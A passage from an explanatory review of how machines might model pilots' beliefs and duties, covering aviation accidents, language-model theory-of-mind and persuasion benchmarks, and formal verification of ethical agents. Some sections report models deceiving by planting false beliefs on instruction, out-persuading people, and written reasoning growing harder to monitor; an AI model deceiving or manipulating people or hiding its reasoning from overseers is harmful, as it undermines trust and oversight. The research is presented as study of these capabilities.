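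Ten runs can't cover every way the timing might vary, so Rungta and colleagues also ran a systematic search. A single run took about 15 minutes to generate, and they estimated that generating all of them would take weeks, so they tried only the shortest, median and longest duration for each activity. About a third of these runs ended in a collision. This is not the probability of a collision, because the search didn't weight runs by how likely they were and the starting conditions were those of the accident.

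In all ten simulations, the controller finished dealing with the Friedrichshafen flight only after TCAS had issued its instructions, whereas in the real accident he finished before TCAS had announced the traffic. The search found runs with the real order of events, only some of which ended in a collision, so the late flight was not the only cause.

Brahms can handle uncertain beliefs, but this model changed every belief with certainty, so only the timing varied. The results can't show how often crews would make the same choice between a controller and a machine.

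A strict rule that every crew must follow TCAS would have prevented the collision without any machine representing a belief, but such a rule protects a crew only if the other crew also follows it. The Boeing's pilots followed TCAS, which led them into an aircraft whose pilots had given the controller priority. Sharing information would also help. In some further runs, the controller spoke so late that the pilots had already reported the TCAS instructions to him, and he took them into account. A data link could give him those instructions sooner, so Überlingen supports telling people what a machine has advised more than it supports building a logic of belief.

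### Germanwings 9525 and the assumed intention

On 24 March 2015, the captain of a flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf left the cockpit. The co-pilot locked him out and set the autopilot to descend. The aircraft crashed in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

Airlines strengthened their cockpit doors after the hijackings of 11 September 2001. The lock has to work in two kinds of emergency. If the pilots are unconscious, a crew member in the cabin must be able to get in, so an emergency code opens the door after 30 seconds. If a hijacker has forced someone to enter the code, the pilots must be able to keep the door shut, so they can cancel the request from inside. The design relies on anyone who refuses entry from inside the cockpit having a good reason.

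Kammueller and Kerber (2016), in *Investigating airplane safety and security against insider threats using logical modeling*, used Isabelle, another proof assistant, to examine the rules for the cockpit door. Their model has a cabin, a door, a cockpit, a pilot, a co-pilot and a flight attendant. They proved that the crew can enter the cockpit when the door is in its normal state and that nobody can enter when it is locked. The design therefore works as intended, but an insider can still crash the aircraft.

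The insider is a fourth character, Eve. Kammueller and Kerber assume that she has reached a "tipping point", meaning that she has a motive and is in a psychological state other than happy. They also assume that she can then act as Charly. From these assumptions they prove that Eve can bring the aircraft down, even though a general rule forbids anyone outside the crew from doing so. The model doesn't infer her bad intention from her actions. It also reduces psychology to a few labels, such as "depressed" and "revenge", and Kammueller and Kerber doubt that any of their motive labels fits the real co-pilot.

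After the crash, many airlines began requiring two authorised people in the cockpit at all times. In the model, this becomes a rule that nobody may change the aircraft's position unless at least two people are in the cockpit. Kammueller and Kerber prove that under this rule, Eve can't crash the aircraft while the captain is locked outside.

The proof doesn't cover every case, because the rule as printed only counts the people in the cockpit. If Alice joins Charly there, the count reaches two and Eve can crash the aircraft again. In real life, the second person might notice what was happening and open the door, but the model doesn't include that. The rule would also stop a well-meaning pilot alone in the cockpit from making an emergency landing. On a real aircraft, the controls still respond to one person, so the rule works only if people follow it.

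Kammueller and Kerber acknowledge that a model always leaves things out and that it is hard to tell whether anything omitted was essential. They also ask how anyone could be sure that no other scenario defeats the two-person rule. They sketch an extension that would explore how one situation leads to another but don't carry it out.

Ahrenbach's logic would give a badly wrong account of this flight. Ahrenbach assumes that pilots do only what they believe to be safe, so his logic would imply that the co-pilot didn't realise he was descending towards the mountains. Ahrenbach's proposed monitor would then have dimmed some displays to draw the co-pilot's attention to the altitude.

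The best evidence of danger was outside the aircraft, with a doctor who had declared the co-pilot unfit to work that day. The co-pilot hadn't told the airline, and medical confidentiality prevented the doctor from doing so. Relaxing confidentiality might reveal some dangerous pilots, but Kammueller and Kerber warn that it might also discourage pilots from seeking help for fear of losing their jobs.

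### What an automated crew member would have to know

Alves and colleagues consider an airliner in which an automated system replaces one of the two pilots. Airline pilots divide the work between a pilot flying and a pilot monitoring, and the system would have to take either role. It would therefore have to represent the procedures for every phase of flight, what the human pilot should be doing at each moment, and which tasks the pilot has finished or still has to do.

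It would also need to monitor the pilot. Alves and colleagues' requirements call for the system to check whether the pilot is responsive, collect biometric data where appropriate and compare the pilot's actions with standard procedure. If an instruction or action is unexpected, the system asks about it. If the pilot doesn't answer, it makes its alerts more urgent, and when it assumes that the pilot is incapacitated, it announces that it is taking control. The requirements give the time limits for a reply only as "XX seconds", although a few seconds could decide the outcome.

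Most of these requirements concern what the pilot does. What the pilot believes becomes important when the pilot and the system disagree. According to Alves and colleagues, an essential and possibly the only reason for having two pilots is that each can give the other a second opinion. To give a good one, the system may need to understand where the pilot thinks they are and how the pilot thinks they got there. For example, the pilot may be following an outdated edition of a procedure. The system would then have to recognise that the pilot was out of date, not careless, and decide whether the change was important enough to insist on.

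It might also have to change the pilot's mind. Alves and colleagues point out that research on explainable AI usually treats the listener as a neutral observer who just needs information. But in many crashes, the pilot flying had already made a wrong assessment and kept to it. On Air India Flight 855 in 1978, the captain's attitude indicator wrongly showed a bank to the right, so he banked steeply to the left. The flight engineer tried to direct his attention to the working instruments, but the captain didn't consult them.

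Applied to the three accidents, the requirements would help in some ways and leave a hard problem in each case:

| Accident | What the system would do | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Air France 447 | Warn the pilot about dangerous control inputs | Finding words that work on someone who has already disregarded the alarm |
| Überlingen | Ask the crew about an unexpected radio call | Resolving the conflict in less than 35 seconds |
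| Germanwings 9525 | Act to avoid the ground | A human pilot can override the system |

The last row results from a deliberate choice. Alves and colleagues want human pilots to be able to overrule the automation and record their disagreement, which makes sense when the machine is wrong. An exception for malicious pilots would require the machine to recognise malice, and if it mistook a good pilot for a malicious one, it could stop that pilot from saving the aircraft.

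The automation also couldn't hand over control when conditions became too difficult, as autopilots do now, because the only human pilot might be busy fighting a fire. Alves and colleagues call this the "never give up" requirement. On a flight like Air France 447, the system could offer to hold pitch and thrust constant while the pilot worked out what was wrong. Human pilots are advised to do the same when they lose airspeed data, but nobody could certify it as safe.

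### Explaining a crew's beliefs is easier afterwards

All these models were built with hindsight, so they don't show that a machine could have worked out what the crew believed or intended while there was still time to help. Ahrenbach relied on the French investigators' final report on Air France 447, which took three years to publish, and so did Fouillard and colleagues. Rungta and colleagues started from conditions that they knew had led to a collision, and Kammueller and Kerber assumed that someone on board was malicious.

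Unlike an investigator, a machine on board can ask the pilot questions. Asking "Do you think we're too fast or too slow?" would have divided many of the 903 scenarios into two groups that needed different help. But answering takes time and attention. The pilot may misunderstand the question or be too busy to reply, and a malicious pilot can lie.

If the aircraft is in a stall, the pilot should push the stick forward whatever mistaken belief made him pull it back, so the machine may not need to identify that belief before recommending the action. It needs a theory about his beliefs only to decide how to persuade him. When several theories remain plausible, it can address more than one in a short message, such as "We're too slow, the stall protection is off, push forward".

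That assumes the assistant itself knows what is happening. On Air France 447, the aircraft's computers had changed the control mode, so an assistant could have reported the change with confidence. But it would also have received the faulty airspeed readings that misled the pilot. It might have made some use of groundspeed and older air data, as Alves and colleagues suggest, but its belief about the stall would still have been uncertain.

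False alarms are another problem, and studying only accidents hides it. Suppose a crew has a dangerous false belief on one flight in 10,000, and a monitor detects 99% of these cases but raises a false alarm on 1% of all other flights. In a million flights, it would correctly flag 99 crews and wrongly flag about 10,000, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be right. Such an alarm could justify questioning the pilot, but not taking control.

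A fair test would have to include ordinary flights and hide the outcome from the program. Researchers could give it the data up to a certain moment, ask it what the pilot believed then, and compare its answer with what the pilot said. In a simulator, they could pause the session to ask the pilot. The test should also include pilots who knowingly depart from procedure for a good reason, because a program that classifies every departure as a mistake would do well on accident reports but badly in service.

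## What language models add, and where they fail

The programs in the earlier sections needed somebody to put the situation into formulas first. Bringsjord and colleagues, for example, had to assume that their drones could turn sensor readings into accurate logical formulas. A language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, can start from ordinary words. An engineer could give it the controller's transcript, the pressure setting and the captain's remark about getting below the cloud, and ask what altitude she thinks she is at. Nobody has to list such remarks as relevant evidence beforehand.

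That removes a serious obstacle, but an assistant built this way would still have to draw the right conclusion about the captain's beliefs, use that conclusion when choosing what to do, and weigh its duties consistently. A model can be good at one of these tasks and bad at another, so researchers increasingly test each one separately.

### Working out what someone believes

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the debate over whether language models have this ability began when Kosinski reported in 2023 that models such as GPT-3.5 passed classic tests for it. Nobody had trained the models for these tests. Critics replied that the models might have seen similar stories before or learned superficial cues. On a harder test, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B did slightly better than chance.

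Nested beliefs are still difficult for much newer models, at least in some formats. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) tested current models on 900 questions about 100 stories. It asked each question in two formats, one requiring the model to produce its own answer and the other offering seven options, including "I don't know".

| Model | Correct in its own words | Correct with seven options |
|---|---|---|
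| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34.0% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.2% | 44.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 36.2% | 30.0% |

A fourth model, GPT-6 Sol, gained only 2.9 points from the options, which is too small a difference to be statistically significant.

Claude Opus 5.5 does about as well as the other models on the open questions, though its multiple-choice results alone would suggest that it had nearly mastered nested belief. The options may help it by showing what kind of answer the question calls for. In a cockpit, a designer could give the model a short list of options, such as "she thinks she is above the minimum", "she thinks she is below it" and "she is unsure". But the designer would have to foresee the relevant beliefs, which a language model was supposed to make unnecessary.

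### Using the answer

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) uses much simpler stories, with two sentences each and no nested beliefs. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to say whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report the mould, and, if she paid, whether that was reasonable. The dataset has 1,147 such stories, set in places like hospitals, schools and offices. Three people checked each one.

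A later version of the paper includes GPT-5, so the table covers models released from 2024 to 2025, all of which now have successors. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
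| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

The low scores in the last column are worse than guessing, so the models were making a systematic mistake. They tended to condemn people like Mary for ignoring a fact, even though the models had answered the first question by saying that those people didn't know it.

One of GPT-4o's answers shows how this happens. Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying it. GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep a safe distance and call animal control. Asked to think step by step, it reasoned that the toolbox contained a dangerous snake, that the neighbour would care about safety, and that offering to help would risk a bite. This reasoning is sensible except that the neighbour doesn't know about the snake. An assistant that reasoned this way would expect the mistaken captain to climb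 because the aircraft is too low, and would call her reckless when she didn't. The question-answering programs that Pollack criticised had the same fault.

Gu and colleagues then reminded each model of its answer to the first question before asking the other two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on predicting what people would do, and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judging whether their behavior was reasonable. Asking the model to think step by step raised them to only 77.2% and 39.4%.

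This is some of the best evidence that explicit representation helps, because the reminder is a stored statement about a belief, placed where the model can use it. The evidence is imperfect, though, because the reminder also hints that the person's awareness matters to the question, as Gu and colleagues point out. A stored statement also isn't always enough. Even with the reminder, GPT-4o scored only 42.2% on the last question.

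In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (October 2026) repeated the test on three fairly small models whose weights are public. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, was right 99.4% of the time about what people knew but only 28.9% of the time about what they would do. A reminder raised the second figure to 63.2%, or to 69.7% when combined with a little extra training on related questions. Worked examples raised it to 66.0% but cut the model's score on judging whether the behaviour was reasonable from 26.2% to 14.0%. Helping an assistant predict what the captain will do could therefore make it worse at judging whether her behaviour is reasonable.

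Saxena and colleagues asked whether such models lack the ability to apply a belief or have it but fail to use it. The models improved with examples and extra training, which shows that ordinary testing understates what they can do. But the examples and training also supplied new information, so the models may not have had the knowledge beforehand.

The gap isn't universal either. On OpenToM, it was at most 8.5 points for all three models, and on another test set, DynToM, one model did better at applying mental states than at identifying them. The figures also depend on how researchers run the test. When Gu and colleagues ran SimpleToM, the same Llama model scored 88.1%, 38.5% and 54.6% on the three questions, so its judgments were slightly better than guessing in their run and much worse in the repeat.

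### From a belief to a finished task

Predicting what Mary will do takes one step, but an assistant has to use what it knows throughout a series of actions. *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (2026) follows models from inferring beliefs to completing tasks. Given the correct beliefs and asked only which source to use, five model set-ups chose correctly in all 218 cases, and a 9B-class model did so in 216. Yet the 9B model completed only one or two of 40 tasks when it had to continue on its own.

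The larger commercial models completed 37 to 40 of the 40, so this failure doesn't affect all current systems. Giving them the correct beliefs didn't always help, and the Claude model's score dropped from 38 to 37.

A correct choice is also weak evidence that a model has the beliefs right. In the same 218 cases, the GPT model chose correctly 183 times, but in 70 of those its table of who believed what contained at least one error. In 26 cases, the Gemini model got its whole table right but made the wrong choice. An assistant could correctly warn the captain for a bad reason, perhaps because it thinks she has fallen asleep, and its next step might then be wrong.

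### Asking, telling and persuading

Once the assistant knows what the captain believes, it may need to change her mind. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tests this kind of persuasion with a game called MindGames. A persuader wants a target to choose one of three policy proposals, say proposal A. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of AI systems and the speed of their development, so there are nine facts in total. The target doesn't know four of these facts and initially prefers C. It will switch to A if it learns a particular two of the four, but to B if it learns all four. The persuader may not lie, so to win it must reveal some of the facts and withhold others.

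The persuader can see what the target knows and wants in one condition, but has to ask in the other. The target is a simple program that answers such questions honestly, never volunteers information and ignores rhetoric. Revealing facts at random would win at most about 7.5% of games.

OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of the games when it could see the target's knowledge and values, but didn't do significantly better than a 10% baseline when it had to ask. Moore and colleagues repeated the game with a later model, o3, in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026):

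| Persuader | Target's mental states visible | Target's mental states hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 22% | 29% |
| o3 | 65% | 6% |

When the mental states were hidden, people asked 6.1 questions and revealed 2.5 facts on average. o3 asked 4.7 questions and revealed 5.3 facts, which is a poor strategy in a game that players lose by revealing too much. Moore and colleagues suggest that people use a causal model of how beliefs and desires produce choices, and that o3 relies on learned associations. They acknowledge other explanations, such as weak planning over several steps or trouble with an unusually uncooperative partner.

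Failing to ask is also a problem outside games. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) cites a set of programming tasks with vague instructions, on which AI agents rarely asked for clarification and instead proceeded confidently. The same failure would matter for the robot in Briggs's thought experiment, which could tell an honest user from a malicious one only by discussing the order first.

The next MindGames experiment had a more worrying result. Moore and colleagues replaced the program with people playing the same role, and o3 won 51% of the games with hidden mental states, while human persuaders won 34%. The human targets revealed more than the program had and may have responded to rhetoric. The sample was small, partly because the researchers excluded 182 of the 413 games. In those games, the human target had not followed the assigned values at the start. Still, a model can apparently be good at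 changing a person's mind even if it is bad at finding out what that person believes. An assistant that misunderstands why the captain is descending might talk her out of a sound decision.

MindGames involves conversation, but an agent can also change beliefs by arranging what people see. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) adapts the story of Sally and Anne so that the model has to bring about a belief instead of reading about the marble. Its goal might be for Sally to believe the marble is in the basket when it is in the box. The model then has to send characters in and out of rooms and move objects until the goal is met. Some goals concern nested beliefs, and some combine up to three such requirements.

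Six models attempted 600 tasks, and 40 human participants together attempted each task once. GPT-5 succeeded about 80% of the time and was the only model to beat the human participants, though its results varied more between settings, such as a hotel and a military base. It did about as well at producing false beliefs as at answering questions about them. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about one-eighth as high when it had to act as when it answered questions. The characters only watched, which made the planning easier than it would be with a real crew.

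All the models were better at producing true beliefs than false ones, and Slater and colleagues call this a positive signal for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. That seems too generous, because planting a false belief takes the extra work of hiding something, and the human participants found it harder too. The scores measure how well a model can deceive when told to, not how willing it is to deceive.

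High average accuracy can also hide rare but serious mistakes. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), models played opposing leaders in simulated nuclear crises and predicted each other's moves on an escalation scale where all-out nuclear war scored 1,000 points. Claude's predictions were off by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. GPT-5.2 also tended to underestimate how aggressive its opponents would be. The predictions were often good, but some were badly wrong when the stakes were highest. Such errors matter because an assistant most needs to predict people who act unusually in an emergency.

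### Weighing duties

Knowing what the captain believes doesn't settle whether to override her. *MoReBench* (2025) tests how well models handle such conflicts by grading their reasoning, whichever option they choose. In some of its 1,000 scenarios a person asks for advice, and in others an AI system must act by itself. For these scenarios, 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning, each weighted by importance. A criterion might require the reasoning to mention a particular person's interests or explain why one consideration outweighs another.

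The table shows the share of criteria that four models' reasoning satisfied under three headings. These models date from 2025.

| Model | Identifies what matters | Explains how to weigh it | Avoids harmful advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 51.5% | 84.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 52.8% | 43.3% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.1% | 26.9% | 79.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.1% | 65.1% | 83.9% |

All four were much better at avoiding harmful advice than at explaining how competing considerations fit together. The criteria may account for part of the difference, since a model can avoid harmful advice by saying little but can't explain a trade-off that way. Scores on mathematics and coding tests didn't predict scores on MoReBench. The grader was another language model, which agreed with human experts often but not always.

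MoReBench grades each answer on its own, so it would not detect a model that reasons well about a dilemma but reaches the opposite verdict when the question is rephrased. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026) tests for this by presenting 14 dilemmas, on subjects such as medical triage and collateral damage in war, in four forms that differ in their use of negation. For the cockpit, two of the forms might be "Should the assistant take control?" and "Should the assistant refrain from taking control?" A model that answers yes to one should answer no to the other. The test measures only whether the verdicts agree, so a model that always took control would pass even when taking control was wrong.

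*Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which models mishandled negation and changed their answers when the formatting or the choice of examples changed. A prover would treat both cockpit questions as the same formula, so it would give the same answer each time, though that answer could still be wrong.

### A record of beliefs inside the model

A model's answers can't show whether it keeps track of beliefs internally or relies on surface patterns in the text. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, examined the internal workings of three models with public weights, including Llama-3-70B. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each passing lists of numbers to the next. The researchers changed some of these numbers partway through and observed the effect on the answer.

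In their stories, two characters in a restaurant each fill an opaque container. One of the experiments works like this:

1. In the first story, Bob fills a container with beer and then Carla fills another with coffee. The model answers correctly that Carla believes hers contains coffee.
2. In the second story, Carla comes first and fills hers with tea. The model answers "tea".
3. The researchers run the first story again, but at one layer they replace the numbers at the end of the prompt with those from the second story.

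If they do this in a late layer, the model answers "tea", because the numbers already contain the answer from the second story. If they do it somewhat earlier, between layers 34 and 52, the model answers "beer", which was wrong in both runs. This happens because the numbers at this stage stand for something like "the drink mentioned first" rather than a particular drink. The drink mentioned first was tea in the second story but is beer in the first. The model then looks back through the text to find that drink, which is why Prakash and colleagues call the mechanism a lookback.

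Another lookback deals with what characters can see. If the story states that Carla can't observe Bob, the model answers "unknown" when asked what she thinks his container holds. When the researchers replace the model's internal numbers for that sentence with those from a story where she can observe him, the answer changes to the name of the drink.

The researchers used their theory of how the model works to predict a specific wrong answer, "beer", and the model gave it. This is much stronger evidence than a pattern that merely accompanies correct answers. The result supports the objection that a machine may carry information about beliefs even if nobody gave it a logic of belief, and it weakens the reply that engineers can't find or correct such information.

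But it falls well short of showing that the models understand minds. Each experiment used 80 examples that the model had already answered correctly, so the results don't explain its failures. In the main stories, a character either knows what a container holds or has no idea, and nobody holds a false belief as the captain does. Prakash and colleagues do report that the mechanism also appears in a second set of stories called BigToM. The instructions also told the model to answer "unknown" when a character was unaware. Much of the machinery links a name, an object and a drink, and a model could use the same links to track which shelf holds which box. Only the part about who can see whom is specific to people. The experiments also tested only answers to questions, so they don't show whether the model would use this information when choosing an action.

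### Does written reasoning count as a record?

Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This text is easier to read than the numbers in a model's internal layers, since anybody can understand a sentence like "the captain thinks she is at 3,000 feet". But an explicit representation has to be something the program reasons from, as well as something it can report. A STRIPS planner meets that condition, because deleting a precondition changes which plans it can find, whereas deleting a sentence from a language model's written reasoning may or may not change what the model does.

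Gu and colleagues' reminders show that written statements can affect the answer. However, *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026) reports that the actions GPT-4o predicted from mental states were unrelated to the mental states it inferred from actions. What the model says the captain believes would therefore be a poor guide to its prediction of what she will do. In MoReBench, the quality of a model's written reasoning correlated only moderately with the quality of its final answer (0.47 after adjusting for length, 0.21 without the adjustment). With so few models, neither correlation was statistically significant.

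Smaller models also often scored higher than larger ones from the same family on MoReBench's main measure. MoReBench suggests that larger models can do more of the reasoning internally, while smaller ones have to write it out. If so, the written reasoning may become less complete as models improve. For commercial models, the graders usually saw only a summary of the reasoning, which is even further removed from the process that produced the answer. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor.

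Written reasoning can still serve as an explicit representation, but a designer has to test whether it does in each case. For the altimeter assistant, the designer could change "the captain thinks she is at 3,000 feet" to "the captain knows she is at 2,000 feet" in the model's reasoning and let the model continue. If the plan stays the same on flights where the difference should matter, the sentence doesn't affect the plan and isn't serving as a representation of what the captain believes.

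### Leaving the reasoning to another program

A hybrid system avoids this problem by using the language model only to read the text and leaving the reasoning to another program. *ToM-LM* (2024) delegates questions about beliefs to an external program that works with formal statements. In the altimeter assistant, the language model could turn a transcript into statements such as B(captain, altitude > 2500), and a planner or prover could work out what follows. If the plan depends on that statement, anyone can trace how.

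*DEL-ToM* (2025) instead uses logic to produce training data. It applies the product update of dynamic epistemic logic to simple stories to compute the correct beliefs after every event. It then uses these traces to train a second model to score reasoning, and the scores guide a small language model as it works on a story. This method relies less on the translation, but the language model still does the final reasoning, so there is no guarantee that each step is valid.

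The first design depends on accurate translation. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2024) measured how accurately models turn sentences about belief into formal ones. Llama 3.1 8B, constrained by software to follow the formal language's grammar, produced exactly the expected formula for 81% of sentences and an equivalent one for 91%. When it wrote in a lower-level version of the notation, the figures dropped to 34% and 42%. Translating into a notation close to ordinary language is therefore much more reliable, even if another program has to convert the result afterwards.

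Even 91% accuracy per statement is too low for a long description. If a cockpit transcript needs ten statements and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.91 to the tenth power, or about 39%. Newer and larger models probably do better, but even at 99% per statement, about one description in ten would contain an error. A prover will reason correctly from the wrong statement, and can therefore prove that the captain needs no warning when one is needed.

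Obligations raise the same difficulty. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a language model called Gemma-4 31B extracted moral dilemmas from four classic books and wrote each as a premise and two duties. A solver, which is a program that finds out whether a set of formulas can all be true together, then checked three things:

```
the premise and duty 1 can hold together
the premise and duty 2 can hold together
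the premise, duty 1 and duty 2 cannot all hold together
```

The solver rejected 29 of the 185 candidates because they weren't real conflicts as written. It couldn't check whether the 156 that passed were faithful to the books. If the model had invented a duty that no character had, the formulas could still have passed.

Upreti, Ciupa and Belle propose a more ambitious combination in *Towards Developing Ethical Reasoners* (2025). Their system would separate facts about the circumstances from moral objectives, assign probabilities to the facts, and weight each objective according to those facts. It could then choose the action with the highest expected value. However, the weights must add up to 1, so recognising a new duty would reduce the weight of the others even if they were as pressing as before. The paper presents a design but no experiments, and the system would need accurate translation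 as much as the simpler hybrids do.

A consistency check would catch some translation errors in the altimeter case. Suppose the model reads that the captain "is happy she's above 2,500" and writes that she knows it. The assistant also has the true altitude of 2,000 feet, and nobody can know something false, so the prover finds a contradiction and the assistant can ask for a new translation. But if the model attributes the belief to the controller by mistake, there is no contradiction, and the assistant will correct the controller and leave the captain descending. To catch that error, the assistant has to compare the translation with the original words, for instance by turning the formula back into plain English and asking the captain, "Do you think you're above 2,500 feet?"

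## What can be proved about such a system, and what cannot

Even if the assistant starts from correct statements, a mistake in its program could make it choose badly. Testing finds such mistakes only in the situations people think to try. Formal verification is more thorough because it proves mathematically that a program, or a model of one, meets a requirement written in logic.

Nobody can write "the machine always does the right thing" as a formula while people disagree about what is right. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) suggest two kinds of property that engineers can check instead. The first is that the program applies its ethical principles correctly, which usually means that it always chooses the option they rank as least bad. The second is that the principles themselves are right, which engineers probe with scenarios such as a house on fire.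 A program can pass the first check and still fail the second if it correctly applies a bad principle.

Explicit representation makes the first check much easier. Dennis and Fisher think that formally verifying a system that has learned its ethics from data may be beyond present methods, which leaves only ordinary testing. If the system stores what it has learned as explicit rules, established formal verification methods can be used.

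### An aircraft that chooses the least bad plan

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (2013), created a programming language called Ethan and used it to write agents that control an unmanned aircraft. Each agent has explicit beliefs, goals and intentions, and a library of plans written by its programmers. These plans follow the Rules of the Air, aviation's equivalent of the highway code. The agent considers ethics only when it has no plan left or its plan isn't working. It then asks a separate planner for new plans, each labelled with the ethical concerns it might breach, and compares them like this:

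```
1.  Compare the most serious concern that each plan breaches.
    The plan whose worst breach is less serious is better.
2.  If the worst breaches are equally serious, find the highest rank
    at which the plans breach different numbers of concerns.
    The plan with fewer breaches at that rank is better.
```

In one test case, another aircraft approaches head on. The rules require a right turn, but after the turn the two aircraft are still on a collision course. The agent has no other plan, so it requests more plans and receives three. A higher rank means a more serious concern.

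| Plan | Concerns it might breach, with their ranks |
|---|---|
| Turn left | The rule about turning right (2) |
| Make an emergency landing | The 500-foot rule on low flying (2); hitting objects on the ground (3); hitting an aircraft (4) |
| Return to base | Hitting an aircraft (4) |

The agent turns left, because the worst breach in that plan is less serious than the worst breach in any other. The intruder matches the turn. The two remaining plans, landing and returning to base, both risk hitting an aircraft. Landing also breaches two other concerns, so the agent returns to base, and this works.

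Dennis and colleagues verified the agent by model checking. They let the intruder appear or disappear at any moment and let each plan succeed or fail. For each of the four concerns, they checked that if the agent believes its chosen plan breaches that concern, it also believes that every plan it hasn't tried breaches something at least as serious. All four properties held. Each check explored 54 states and took between 21 and 25 seconds on a desktop computer.

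The four properties don't quite prove that the agent always makes the best choice. An agent that made an emergency landing before trying to return to base would also satisfy them, because both plans risk hitting an aircraft and the properties don't depend on how many other concerns a plan breaches. Dennis and colleagues say that further properties of the same kind could close this gap.

A longer article by Dennis, Fisher, Slavkovik and Webster followed in 2016. In its emergency-landing case, which Dennis and Fisher summarise, the aircraft may be able to land in an empty field, on an empty public road, in a field with overhead power lines or in a field with people in it. The model checker tried every combination of available sites and confirmed that the aircraft would land on the road only if there was no empty field. Dennis lists three ways in which the group varied the aircraft's situation:

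| What the model checker varied | What it confirmed |
|---|---|
| Which concerns each plan breached | The aircraft always chose the least unethical plan |
| Which plans were available | It landed on a road only if no field was available |
| Whether each plan succeeded | It always chose the least unethical plan |

The first row is the most general, but the number of cases grows quickly. With four concerns, a plan can breach any of 16 combinations, so three plans give 4,096 cases. With ten concerns, three plans give more than a billion. In the 2013 paper, Dennis and colleagues called their work preliminary and left open how well it would scale.

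The method also leaves out much that would matter in flight. The ranking ignores probability, so a plan with a one-in-a-million chance of hitting a person counts as worse than one certain to wreck a power line. The agent has beliefs about its own situation but none about anyone else's mind. Dennis and colleagues mention that the intruder might be malicious or a badly trained new pilot, but the agent treats the two cases alike.

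The system reasons about ethics only when it has run out of ordinary plans. This design assumes, as *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) states, that testing or verification has already made normal operation ethical. But the mistaken captain's descent looks like normal operation, so an assistant built this way might never reach the part of its program that compares harms.

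### The Four Steps

Bringsjord and colleagues at Rensselaer have a more ambitious goal. Their "Four Steps" are meant to end in a robot that engineers can formally verify to always act in accordance with an ethical theory:

1. Choose one or more ethical theories and write them in a formal language such as DCEC.
2. Automate the proofs about which actions the theory allows.
3. Build this reasoning into the robot's operating system.
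4. Put the result into a physical robot.

The third step is a security measure: Bringsjord and colleagues want every program on the robot to go through an "ethical substrate" underneath. Other software can tamper with a safeguard that runs on top of the operating system, and such a safeguard covers only the dangers its designers thought obvious. The substrate would help against rogue software, but it can block only the actions it identifies as wrong. Briggs's robot knocked down the tower of cans after an order to go straight, and a substrate with the same rules would have let the order through.

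In the hospital case, they report completing only the first step. They had implemented part of the reasoning for the second. The third was incomplete, although they say finishing it would require no new research, and the fourth was therefore only partly finished. The case shows how the steps are supposed to fit together, but it isn't an example of a verified moral machine.

Proving something about one decision also differs from proving something about all of them. When ShadowProver finds a proof that an action is forbidden, anyone can check it. A guarantee that the robot will *always* comply has to cover every situation it could meet. The unmanned aircraft has such a guarantee for a small set of situations because its program is simple enough to search. Bringsjord and colleagues want their reasoners to attempt problems that no program can solve in every case, which makes an advance guarantee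 much harder to give.

*Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (2016) proves a general result of this kind. It treats an agent as any rule that turns its history of inputs and outputs into a next action, and shows that no program can decide, for every such agent, whether it obeys a given non-trivial set of duties. Engineers can still verify particular agents, as the aircraft example shows, but they have to design a machine to be verifiable because they can't count on being able to verify whatever they build.

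Even if somebody completed the Four Steps, they could claim only that the robot would act in accordance with the theory as formalised, given the robot's beliefs. Fisher made this point in a 2015 talk, saying that engineers verify "not what system does, but what it tries to do" and why.

### What a certifier would have to ask

Regulators benefit from knowing why a system acted. *Towards a framework for certification of reliable autonomous systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) compares two cars that break the speed limit. One has a false belief about the limit, and the other believes that speeding is the only way to avoid an accident. A regulator could tell them apart from a record of the beliefs behind each decision, but not from a record of their speeds. This is a solid argument for representing beliefs explicitly, though it concerns the machine's own beliefs and not its beliefs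 about other people.

Their framework divides an autonomous system into three layers, which would look something like this for the altimeter assistant:

| Layer | What it does | In the cockpit |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Controls the machine moment by moment | Levels the aircraft off |
| Rules | Follows stated rules in normal operation | Warns the captain below 2,500 feet |
| Principles | Decides when to break a rule | Takes control from a captain who insists on descending |

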